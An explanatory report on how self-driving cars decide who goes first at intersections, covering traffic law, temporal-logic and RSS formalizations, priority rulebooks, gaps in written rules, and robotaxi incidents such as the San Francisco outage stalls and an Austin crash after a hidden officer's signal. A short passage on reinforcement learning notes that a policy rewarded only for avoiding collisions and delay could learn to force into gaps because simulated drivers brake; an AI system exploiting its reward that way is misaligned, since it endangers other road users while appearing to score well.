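# How self-driving cars could learn what people expect at busy intersections, and how that could be shown to be safe

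## What must a self-driving car decide at a busy intersection?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, with no human at the wheel. The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles this way (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). On an open road, the car mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from other vehicles. At a busy intersection, it also has to decide when to enter a piece of road that someone else wants to use, while the people around it are making the same decision.

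Engineers usually divide driving into four jobs. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as the positions of a van and a cyclist and the color of the traffic light. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and braking. Intersections are hard mostly because of prediction and planning. The two depend on each other there, since an oncoming driver's next move depends partly on what the car does now.

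Working systems don't always have a separate program for each of the four jobs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer checks those paths. Other developers rely more on a single "end-to-end" network that runs from sensor data to driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on such a network adds risk, because even the best models still hallucinate. He has a commercial interest in that argument, as does Aurora, a driverless-truck company that also mixes learned parts with written rules and expects that no system sold as end-to-end will be so in practice. In all of these designs,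 the policy is the part that turns what the car perceives into what it does next.

### Who goes first

Right of way is the legal right to go first where two paths meet. How a driver works out who has it depends on the intersection.

Traffic signals let most conflicting streams go at different times. A green arrow gives a protected left turn, with oncoming traffic held at red. A plain green light or a flashing yellow arrow gives only a permitted left turn. The University of Idaho's *Left Turn Phasing*, a chapter for traffic engineers, explains that the driver may then go but must first judge that the gap in oncoming traffic is large enough.

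At an all-way stop, every driver stops, and the first to arrive goes first under the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*. If two arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. The same rules apply at an uncontrolled intersection, which has no signs or lights, except that drivers don't have to stop first and traffic on the through road has priority at a T-junction. When signals fail, drivers stop and then proceed with caution, and the driver on the left again yields in a tie under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21800*. These rules don't determine who goes first when four cars reach an all-way stop at once, one from each direction, because each has another on its right, so drivers settle the order by waving or edging forward.

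*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition under which two road users interact when each seems to be acting on the possibility that both intend to be in the same place at the same time soon. By this definition, a car turning left interacts a good deal with oncoming traffic on a permitted turn but not at all on a protected one.

### A left turn with no arrow

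In one example, a self-driving car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic at a signal with no turn arrow. The light is green and about to change. The turn takes about 5 s and oncoming cars travel at 13 m/s (about 47 km/h), so each covers 13 × 5 = 65 m during the turn. Any oncoming car nearer than 65 m is too close. On the far side, a pedestrian is about to step onto the crossing that the car must drive over to leave the intersection.

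The 65 m figure is an engineer's reading of a rule that rests on human judgement. California's left-turn statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21801*, contains no such figure. It requires the turning driver to yield to oncoming vehicles "close enough to constitute a hazard" until the turn is possible "with reasonable safety". Once the driver has yielded and signalled, oncoming drivers must yield to the turning car. The state's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 704. Left Turns (Veh. Code, § 21801)* (2003), bases the test for a hazard on what a reasonably careful person would realise.

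The car must also judge whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Under the New York statute published by the New York State Senate, a driver turning on a plain green light must yield to traffic lawfully within the intersection or an adjacent crosswalk. Someone on the kerb is not yet within the crosswalk but may step into it a second later. According to the California handbook, drivers should treat eye contact as a sign that a pedestrian is ready to cross. This is sensible advice for human drivers, but it is of little use when nobody is in the driver's seat.

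The car must also decide where to wait. The California handbook forbids entering the intersection unless the car can get completely across before the light turns red. Under the Colorado Driver Handbook, as quoted in KMAX 94.3's *Is It Legal in Colorado to Creep Into Intersections While Yellow*, drivers turning left wait behind the line until there is a gap, because a car waiting in the middle blocks emergency vehicles and could be hit by an oncoming driver who runs the red light. Official advice elsewhere is nearly the opposite. In New York, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Intersection protocol you may not be aware of* (2013), a driver may enter on green and wait there if no other car turning left is ahead. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* also permits entering on green, and warns that the driver may have to complete the turn on amber or red.

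Under a strict reading of the California rule, the example car must wait behind the line until it has 65 m of clear road, an empty crossing and enough green left to finish. If the oncoming cars are 4 s apart, or 52 m, no gap is long enough for a car starting from the line, so it waits through the whole green.

Many local drivers instead creep forward into the middle on green, wait there, and finish the turn on amber when the oncoming traffic stops. If creeping forward cuts the rest of the turn to 3 s, the distance needed falls to 39 m, and all of those 52 m gaps become usable, though with only a second to spare.

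Other road users also read each choice as a signal. If the car stays at the line, oncoming drivers will probably assume it will stay there. The driver behind, who expected it to pull forward, may lose patience and squeeze past on the right. Wang and colleagues describe this manoeuvre behind a left-turning car and count it as a slight breach of the rules that helps traffic flow. If the car creeps forward, oncoming drivers will expect it to take the next gap or go at the amber. The pedestrian could think the same movement means the car is about to come through or is getting ready to wait. A wrong guess can have serious consequences here, because a car that starts its turn and then stops for the pedestrian blocks the oncoming lane.

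A driver who finishes a turn on yellow also expects oncoming traffic to stop. It usually does, but a driver too close to the line to stop safely may lawfully continue. PedBikeSafe, a guide to safety measures for pedestrians and cyclists, describes a "yellow trap" at some signals, where the turning driver's light changes to yellow and then red while oncoming traffic still has green. A driver who has learned that yellow means oncoming traffic is stopping will turn into its path.

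### Four layers of rules

*Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) describes four layers that govern behaviour on the road. The laws of physics limit what road users can do, legal rules set what they must and must not do, advisory guidance covers what they should do, and social norms are what they tend to do.

All four bear on the left turn. Assume that an oncoming driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The oncoming car travels 13 m before braking and another 14 m while stopping, 27 m in all. If the turning car pulls out when the oncoming car is closer than that, the other driver can't stop in time. Between 27 m and 65 m, the turn can succeed only if the other driver slows down. Turning in that range is physically possible but probably illegal under the statute, though drivers in some cities do it routinely.

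The layers overlap and conflict. Drivers can be prosecuted for breaking a "must" rule in Britain's Highway Code, but breaking a "should" rule can also count against them in court. Under the Code, flashing the headlights means only "I am here", but British drivers routinely flash to invite someone else to go first, so a car that followed only the Code would miss the invitation. Some local habits have names, such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which the first driver waiting to turn left goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of the oncoming traffic.

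In an earlier survey that Tennant and colleagues cite, 88% of 8,971 respondents in 15 countries agreed that "there are unwritten rules". This is good evidence that people think unwritten rules exist, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on what the rules are, which is the information a car needs.

A car should not necessarily do whatever local drivers do. Wang and colleagues warn that a car which follows only the legal rules may confuse human drivers, but they add that they are not arguing for breaking traffic law. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) reports that California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles comply with the vehicle code except when necessary to enhance the safety of occupants or other road users. This narrow exception easily covers a car that stays in the intersection a moment too long to avoid hitting a pedestrian,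 but it would be harder to apply to one that creeps forward because the driver behind expects it to. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, also separate beliefs about what others will do from beliefs about what they ought to do. A driver may expect a car to creep forward without believing that it should.

### Where a standard gets into the car

Somebody still has to turn all this into software. There are three points at which engineers can build in a standard of conduct.

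Waymo trains its driving policy partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, where the software receives rewards or penalties for what it does. These rewards and penalties set the standard for how the car drives, whether or not that standard was intended. If the reward counted only collisions and delay, the policy could learn to force its way into a 50 m gap, because the simulated oncoming driver would brake.

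The car must also choose between candidate manoeuvres. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how Aurora's trucks do this. The software proposes a broad set of possible manoeuvres, ranks them, starts to follow the best, and repeats this many times a second. For the left turn, the candidates might be to hold at the line, creep forward, go now, or go after the next car. Aurora's engineers write some requirements by hand, such as that the truck never leaves the roadway, and the system learns most of the rest of the ranking from data. Waymo's onboard validation layer also works at this stage, checking each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A separate check like this, which can veto or change a manoeuvre while the car is driving, is a runtime guard.

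The last is grading, which happens after the drive or simulation is over. Waymo uses a learned model called the Critic to search driving logs for poor behaviour, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But by its 2025 account, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so the Critic is not fully independent. If that model gets a situation wrong, both the driving software and the Critic could miss the problem. Waymo publishes no figures on how often this happens.

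A learned policy takes a scene and outputs a manoeuvre for the car, whereas a learned criterion takes a scene and a manoeuvre and outputs a score for how good the manoeuvre is. If the score measures how well the manoeuvre fits what people predict or approve of, the criterion is a human-expectation criterion.

A self-driving car can combine learned and hand-written parts. Its policy could be a network trained on recorded human driving, with a hand-written check that rejects any left turn when another car is within 65 m. Or hand-written code could list the possible manoeuvres, and the car could use a learned score to choose among them. The hand-written check is a simple specification, a statement of acceptable driving against which engineers can test what the car does. Formal models such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and right of way, are more elaborate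 specifications.

The distinction gets blurry when both come from the same recordings. Bagnell explains that Aurora learns its reward, the score for each manoeuvre, by finding the function that makes the driving of human experts most probable. Under the model he cites, known as maximum entropy, the probability of a manoeuvre m is

P(m) = exp(R(m)) / Σ exp(R(m′)),

where R is the reward and the sum runs over all the candidates m′. Suppose that creeping forward and holding at the line are the only two candidates, and that 80 of 100 recorded drivers creep forward. A model that fits those records exactly gives creeping a reward higher by ln(80/20), about 1.4. It does so whether creeping is lawful in that city or not, and whether or not the pedestrian minds. A criterion learned in this way measures what drivers usually do, and calling it a measure of good driving takes a further argument. Aurora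 adds other information: it trains on expert drivers, and it has people label simulated cases where demonstrations are missing or tell the system too little. The hand-written requirements stay in place beside all of this.

So neither the vehicle code nor a record of local habit is enough to decide when the car at the light should go. The remaining questions are which situations the written rules don't cover, what a car could learn to use instead, and how anyone could show that a car driving by a learned standard is safe.

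## How are driving rules written for a machine, and where do they run out?

Before a computer can check whether a car has followed a driving rule, someone has to turn the rule into conditions on things the car can measure, such as positions, speeds and the state of a traffic light. Engineers do this in three main ways. Some write each rule as a logical formula about how a scene unfolds over time, some calculate safe distances from the physics of braking, and others rank the rules and score every possible manoeuvre against them. These methods give different answers for the left turn with no arrow.

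### Yielding as a logical formula

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with extra operators for time. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) uses "always", "eventually" and "until" to write requirements such as always staying in lane and eventually turning left. This basic version, linear temporal logic, can express the order of events but not how long something lasts. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so an engineer can write "within the next second".

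Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used the metric version to write out German intersection rules, drawing on the traffic regulations, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Slightly simplified, their rule for turning left across oncoming traffic is

G [ (left(c) ∧ oncoming(o, c) ∧ straight(o) ∧ ¬priority(c, o)) ⇒ (G ¬endanger(c, o) ∨ ¬inside(c)) ]

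Here c is the self-driving car and o is another vehicle. G means "at every moment from now on", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if ... then". The formula means that at every moment, if the car is turning left, an oncoming vehicle is going straight on, and the signs don't give the car priority over that vehicle, then the car either never endangers it or stays out of the intersection.

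Most of the difficulty is in defining "endanger", for which Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose numbers. In their tests, the turning car endangers the oncoming one if the oncoming car reaches the shared stretch of road less than 1 s after the turning car leaves it, or if the turning car enters less than 0.5 s after the oncoming car leaves. The turning car also endangers the oncoming one if, while the turning car is in the shared stretch, the oncoming car is within 15 m of it and slowing at 1 m/s² or more.

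With these numbers, a turn can satisfy the formula even if it makes an oncoming driver lose nearly half their speed. For example, suppose an oncoming car is 50 m away at 13 m/s when the self-driving car starts its 5 s turn. The oncoming driver brakes at 3 m/s² for 2 s, which takes 20 m and brings the speed down to 7 m/s, then holds that speed and arrives 6.3 s after the turn began. The turn satisfies the formula because the self-driving car has been gone for 1.3 s by then and the other driver braked only while at least 30 m away.

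### Safe distances from the physics of braking

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Because no car can guarantee that it will never be hit, RSS aims only for the car never to cause a crash and to be able to make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

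The best-known part is the following distance. It assumes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- d: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
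- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_r: the least the rear car will brake afterwards
- b_f: the most the front car will brake

Suppose one car is following another, both at 10 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car could travel 5.375 m while responding and 16.53 m while braking, while the front car could stop in 6.25 m, so the gap must be about 15.7 m to avoid a collision. A human driver who keeps a one-second gap at this speed is only 10 m behind.

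The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking rates:

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 13.6 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 15.7 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 21.9 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 10.1 m |

With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car has to assume it could stop instantly. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s², the RSS gap is almost the same as the human's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between caution and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the values. In a queue rolling towards a light, a gap of 15.7 m instead of 10 m leaves more than a car's length of extra space, and another driver may well pull into it.

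RSS comes with a proof that if the rear car keeps to the formula and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, it will not hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in theorem-proving software that RSS prevents collisions between cars following one another. The guarantee lapses if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum. RSS does not specify how the car picks its manoeuvres, so engineers can also use it to check a learned policy.

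Engineers can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much room an oncoming driver needs to stop for a turning car. At 13 m/s, with a one-second response and the same acceleration and moderate braking as before, the oncoming car needs 13 + 1.5 + 32 = 46.5 m. A car 50 m away could therefore stop in time, but that doesn't mean its driver should have to. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful driver never makes anyone else adjust, arguing that a car that changed lanes only when nobody had to react would block traffic in most societies. The 65 m rule for the left turn has a similar flaw, but there the oncoming driver has priority, and a stopping distance alone isn't enough to determine when the turning car may rely on that driver to brake.

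Under RSS, "Right-of-way is given, not taken." A driver with the legal right to go first should still hold back if the other driver isn't giving way and a crash is avoidable. When the light turns amber, a self-driving car turning across traffic should wait until it sees the oncoming car slow down. Waiting also protects it in a yellow trap, where the oncoming traffic still has a green light. If the self-driving car is going straight and a human turns across its path, it must brake if it can, whatever its light shows.

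### Rules in order of priority

A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a priority order. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that the developer nuTonomy used on its cars. Each rule is a function that scores a possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. A speed-limit rule could count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

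For the left turn, a small rulebook might look like this, with the most important rule at the top and purely illustrative scores:

| Rule | Wait behind the line | Creep forward, finish on amber | Go now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit anyone (energy of impact) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't make oncoming drivers slow down (m/s lost) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Don't stop inside the intersection (s) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Don't cause delay (s) | 60 | 15 | 0 |

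The car compares the three options one rule at a time, starting at the top. All three tie on the top rule, and the next rule eliminates "go now". Waiting then ranks above creeping because the car spends no time stopped inside the intersection. If the developer swaps the bottom two rules, creeping ranks higher. The developer can also leave those two unranked, so that the rulebook permits either option and other software chooses. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest open.

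### Where written rules run out

In 2017 Henry Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law, examined Dutch traffic law to find out what it would take to make self-driving cars conform to it. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) summarises his analysis as giving developers three options: design a system that guarantees compliance, build the rules into a model of traffic, or train the system to comply. Prakken concluded that rules should guide a car's behaviour but not govern it, because social conventions, people's goals and common sense also matter and sometimes override the law. He still thought developers would have to specify what the law requires.

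Written rules run out at intersections in five ways, and some of the gaps are much easier to repair than others.

#### Vague terms

Rule 171 of Britain's Highway Code tells drivers at a stop sign to wait for a "safe gap" before moving off. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, wrote this and other junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A person and a car can then use the same text. But Sartor and colleagues point out that phrases such as "take extra care" need additional rules in place of human common sense.

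Collenette and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they turned the Highway Code into 313 Prolog rules. Their program, RoTRA, takes a list of what the car believes about the scene and what it intends to do, finds every rule whose conditions appear on that list, and returns the actions the car must or should take. If a rule depends on a safe gap, another part of the system has to make the hard judgement of whether the gap is safe before the car consults RoTRA.

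The other reply is to choose numbers, as Maierhofer and colleagues and the designers of RSS do. This makes the rule precise but doesn't show that the numbers are right. Three reasonable ways of writing down the same duty to yield can give different results for an oncoming car 50 m away. The car is too close under the 65 m reading of the law but far enough away under the 46.5 m stopping distance. It also satisfies the German formula if its driver slows in good time.

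Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas against recordings from two German intersections with priority signs, and found that almost all drivers obeyed the left-turn rule, so their numbers don't make ordinary driving a violation. But this is weak support for the exact values, since nearly all drivers would have obeyed a more lenient rule too. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. That could save a great deal of work, but when the law contains no number, the number has to come from somewhere else.

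#### Rules that conflict

Suppose a self-driving car is first in line at a red light, waiting to turn left, when an ambulance comes up behind it with no other way through. The law requires the car to stay behind the line and also to let the ambulance pass. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that a human driver can use discretion and cross the line on red, but that this discretion is hard to program.

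A rulebook handles this case well. The developer ranks not hitting anyone above making way for the ambulance, and making way above stopping at the line. If the score for crossing the line grows with distance, the car pulls forward only as far as the ambulance needs. RoTRA's method is cruder. It doesn't check whether its rules conflict, but it labels each action "must" or "should", so a legal duty can take precedence over advice. When two pieces of advice conflict, the car chooses between them.

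RSS avoids some conflicts by design. When cars follow one another, RSS sets an upper limit on the self-driving car's acceleration for each nearby car, and the self-driving car obeys the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that contradictions would appear if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind. A car that has stopped for a pedestrian halfway through a left turn faces this kind of contradiction, because it should stay put for the pedestrian but also get out of the way of oncoming traffic.

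Under a strict priority order, the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. With the example rulebook, the car would sit through an entire green light to avoid slowing an oncoming driver by 0.1 m/s, which no human would do. Censi and colleagues let developers combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so the car could accept a small breach of one rule to avoid a large breach of another, but the developers then have to justify the weights.

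Somebody must also decide which rules take priority. In one example from Censi and colleagues, the car can either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. If the rulebook gives avoiding at-fault collisions priority over avoiding other collisions, the car hits the obstacle. That may be the right choice, but the mathematics works equally well with the two rules reversed. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public discussion. Reed and colleagues want governments, with input from citizens, to define the goals that cars pursue when traffic rules are not enough.

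#### Exceptions that nobody has listed

Most traffic rules have exceptions. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) adds them to the "if" part of the rule. For example, German drivers may turn right on red at a green arrow sign after stopping, so the rule becomes "if the light is red, and the car is not turning right at a green arrow sign, then it must not enter". The rule needs another condition for when a police officer is directing traffic, and another for when the signal is broken.

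Collenette and colleagues found an implicit ranking in the Highway Code: people directing traffic override temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and permanent signs override everyday rules. A program could apply that ranking, although theirs doesn't yet. Their program does label each rule as belonging to ordinary driving or to emergencies, so different rules can apply to the same scene.

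These techniques work for exceptions that someone has thought of. Suppose there has been a crash at the intersection, and a passer-by in a yellow vest is waving the left-turning car through a red light. The passer-by isn't a police officer, but might be the only person who can see that the way is clear, or might be about to send the car into the path of a fire engine. Reed and colleagues, drawing on Prakken, argue that no one can write explicit rules for every such situation, because traffic and surroundings vary too much from place to place and over time.

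Sartor and colleagues instead leave part of the judgement until afterwards. In their simulation, monitoring programs record each apparent violation, and programs called validators then determine whether it deserves a penalty or falls under an exception. A court or regulator could use such a system to avoid penalising violations that had a good reason. However, the car still has to choose what to do at the intersection before this review takes place.

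A developer could add a catch-all rule that makes the car stop whenever it doesn't recognise the situation. Stopping is often sensible, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection blocks other traffic, including fire engines.

Reed and colleagues raise nearly the same objection to training a car on examples, so this gap alone doesn't favour learning. Crashes are rare, and no set of recordings can include every case. Reed and colleagues add that such training wouldn't give the car the reasons its behaviour was right, and that the car couldn't justify its behaviour after a crash.

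#### Four cars at an all-way stop

When four cars reach an all-way stop together, the yield-to-the-right rule doesn't determine which goes first, because each must wait for the car on its right. The rule is already precise, so more precise wording wouldn't help.

Under Germany's "right before left" rule, three cars can get stuck waiting for one another. At a T-junction with no signs, a car coming up the stem must yield to a second car arriving from its right. If the second car wants to turn left into the stem, it must yield to an oncoming third car, which must yield to the first because the first is on its right. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) writes out in temporal logic who goes first when two vehicles arrive at the same moment. For example, a vehicle turning right goes before an oncoming vehicle turning left. Even if each rule for two vehicles is correct,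 the rules together can leave three or four vehicles all waiting for one another.

German law leaves the drivers to resolve this situation themselves. According to Weinreuter, Strelau and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and Simulation of Driving Behavior at Inner City Intersections*, a driver may go ahead of someone who has priority only after the two have communicated. A self-driving car would have to recognise a wave or a nod and be sure the gesture was meant for it.

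Weinreuter and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that gets around this at T-junctions. It uses only the map and the positions and movements of the other vehicles, without messages or gestures, and it also copes when another car yields without having to. Its method for breaking deadlocks builds on an earlier finding that human drivers prefer not to go first in demanding situations like these. This suggests that other drivers will usually let a car go if it makes the first move.

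The program got through every situation in the simulations safely, which is good evidence that a written rule can break a deadlock. The evidence is weaker for real streets, where another driver may lose patience and start at the same moment. Two self-driving cars running the same program could also start together, or both wait, unless there is some way to tell them apart.

Another repair treats the intersection as a game, in which each road user's best move depends on what the others do. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) adds right of way to such a game as a number, from −1 for a car facing a red light to 1 for a pedestrian on the crossing. Where priority is less absolute, as between an oncoming car and one turning left on the same green light, the numbers lie between −0.25 and 0.25. The planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody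 would do better by changing only their own choice. Shu and colleagues report that the system interacted safely with other road users and followed traffic rules, both in simulation and on a full-size shuttle bus.

This planner can account for how the other driver will respond to its own movement, which a fixed yielding rule can't do. At an all-way stop, it gives the car nearest its stop line a neutral value and all the others −1, which settles the order as long as one car is slightly ahead. If two arrive together, the one on the right gets the higher value. With four cars exactly level, this tie-break fails just as the law does, because every car has another on its right.

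Finding an equilibrium also doesn't always settle who goes first. When two cars meet, "I go and you wait" and "you go and I wait" can both be equilibria, and the planner may choose one while the human driver expects the other. Calculating the equilibria can identify the sensible outcomes, but the planner and the human still need some shared expectation to pick the same one.

#### Local practice

Maierhofer and colleagues' stop-sign rule requires a car to stand still for 3 s within 1 m of the line. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of the vehicles never faced a stop sign, so that figure overstates how often drivers stop as the rule requires. Many violators rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it. A car that obeys this rule will often stop for longer than the driver behind expects.

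That could be dangerous. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall (2021), which found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggests that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at intersections probably contributed. The human drivers who hit them may well have been at fault, but a stop that surprises people can still cause a crash.

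A car that follows the rules strictly can still look odd to others. Collenette and colleagues note that the Highway Code allows drivers to leave their headlights off at night on a lit street, which would worry other road users. RoTRA therefore advises the car but leaves the final decision to it.

RSS was meant to leave room for local habits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive but not aggressive driving, and argues that the line between them depends on what a society accepts. Regulators in different places could therefore choose different response times and braking rates. Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it doesn't come from any country's traffic law. Changing a braking rate will make a car follow more closely or pull out sooner, but it won't teach the car a local custom.

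With a rulebook, a developer can start with rules that apply everywhere and rank regional ones below them. Censi and colleagues suggest that the car could also learn some values from data, such as how much space local drivers leave around an obstacle. They claim that this can never compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the safety rules stay at the top. This claim holds only if the safety rules cover the danger and the car perceives the scene correctly.

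Suppose a self-driving car is going straight and an oncoming driver makes a Pittsburgh left, turning across its path as the light changes to green. Under RSS, the car brakes if it can, so the custom probably won't lead to a crash. With a regional rule to pause briefly on green, the car wouldn't need to brake. To write that rule, the developer needs to know that the custom exists and how long local drivers pause, which recordings of traffic could show. The developer must also decide whether the car should make room for a turn that the traffic code forbids, and the recordings can't settle that.

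## What have robotaxis shown at real intersections?

In city traffic, robotaxis have already encountered several of these gaps. In most recorded incidents, a car stopped where other people needed it to keep moving, but in the best-documented one, it moved when it should have stayed still. Videos, city officials and company filings usually establish what the car did, but the reasons are mostly inferred because the driving software is proprietary.

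### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that many Waymo cars then blocked streets and that the company temporarily suspended its service. In videos posted online, some cars stopped abruptly and did not cross, and some had their hazard lights on. Others stopped in the middle of an intersection, and human drivers had to swerve around them.

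California's rule for dead signals is to stop and then proceed with caution. The cars that stopped at the line had obeyed the first half of that rule, but other drivers also expected them to take their turn and keep traffic moving. If a lane would otherwise release a car every 6 seconds, one car that stalls in it for 5 minutes holds up 50 others.

The videos fit several explanations, only one of which is a perception failure: a car might not have detected that the traffic light was out. It might instead have detected this but found no gap that its software rated as safe, because the human drivers weren't taking turns neatly. Or it might have been waiting for advice from remote staff.

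In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) connect stalls like these to a standard fallback called the minimal risk condition. When the system determines that it can't drive safely within its stated conditions, the car slows down, pulls over or stops, and turns on its hazard lights. The reasoning is that a car is less likely to hit anything if it moves less. The hazard lights in San Francisco are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

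The fallback makes sense for one car with a broken sensor, since traffic can usually get around it. Tandon and colleagues point out that it relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. That is harder in a power cut, which can make many cars stop at once. In 2023, around ten robotaxis had similarly stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.

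Tandon and colleagues discuss remote guidance as one remedy, in which a person elsewhere helps the car out of trouble. This also works better for one car than for a fleet. If 100 stopped cars each need 30 s of help and five people are on duty, the last car waits more than 9 minutes for help, and by then the queue behind it may have blocked the next intersection.

Robotaxis have also stalled without a citywide emergency. In March 2026, Waymo cars stalled repeatedly on a right turn in Culver City, near Los Angeles, and held up traffic. Repeated stalls at one turn suggest a lasting cause, such as the layout of the street or an error in the car's map, but it isn't possible to tell which from the stalls alone.

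### An order from an officer who was no longer visible

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which describes Waymo's later recall filing, the car stopped at the line after an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

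A crash report that Waymo sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, appears to describe the same collision. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) has the street names and the day removed, but the crash was in Austin, Texas, that May, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The Waymo car stopped, proceeded "after cross traffic cleared", and then slowed to yield to a car coming from its right. The two collided while the Waymo car was moving at 8 mph (about 13 km/h). Nobody reported an injury, but both cars were towed.

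If the two documents describe the same crash, the earlier one covers the weather, the airbags and the damage but leaves out the most important fact, that an officer had told the Waymo car to stop and was then hidden. It does record that an officer had directed the other car into the intersection. That driver could reasonably assume that the police were holding everyone else back.

The expectation here is that an order to stop remains in force until someone with authority lifts it. Human drivers don't treat a passing truck as permission to go. Engineers could write this in temporal logic as

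G [ stop(p, c) ⇒ (¬enter(c) W release(c)) ]

Here stop(p, c) means that officer p signals car c to stop, enter(c) means that the car enters the intersection, and release(c) means that someone with authority has let it go. W, or "weak until", means that the part before it must stay true until the part after it becomes true, or forever if that never happens. So once an officer signals the car to stop, it must stay out of the intersection until someone with authority releases it.

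A slightly different rule would have allowed the crash:

G [ (visible(p) ∧ stop(p, c)) ⇒ ¬enter(c) ]

This rule forbids entry only while the car can see the officer signalling. By the filing's account, the car complied, since it moved off only after losing sight of the officer.

A learned policy can make the same mistake without any badly written rule. Suppose a network receives only the last 5 s of sensor data, and trucks hide the officer for 8 s. By the time the trucks have passed, the order is no longer in the network's input. TecnoAndroid and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* both conclude that the car kept no memory of the gesture. That is plausible, but the car could also have stored the order and then wrongly treated it as expired when the cross traffic cleared.

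Making orders last longer brings a different risk. If the officer walks away while hidden from view and the traffic lights take over again, a car that strictly follows the first formula will wait forever, becoming another stalled car like those in San Francisco. The formula is easy to write, but somebody has to define what counts as a release. A wave from a second officer probably should count. The officer's departure is a harder case, because the car has to distinguish an officer who has left from one who is behind a truck.

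Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, about four months after the crash. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company completed the update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. The recall, which here means a software change Waymo can make remotely, appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. According to TecnoAndroid, it became public so late partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how the cars should handle hand signals.

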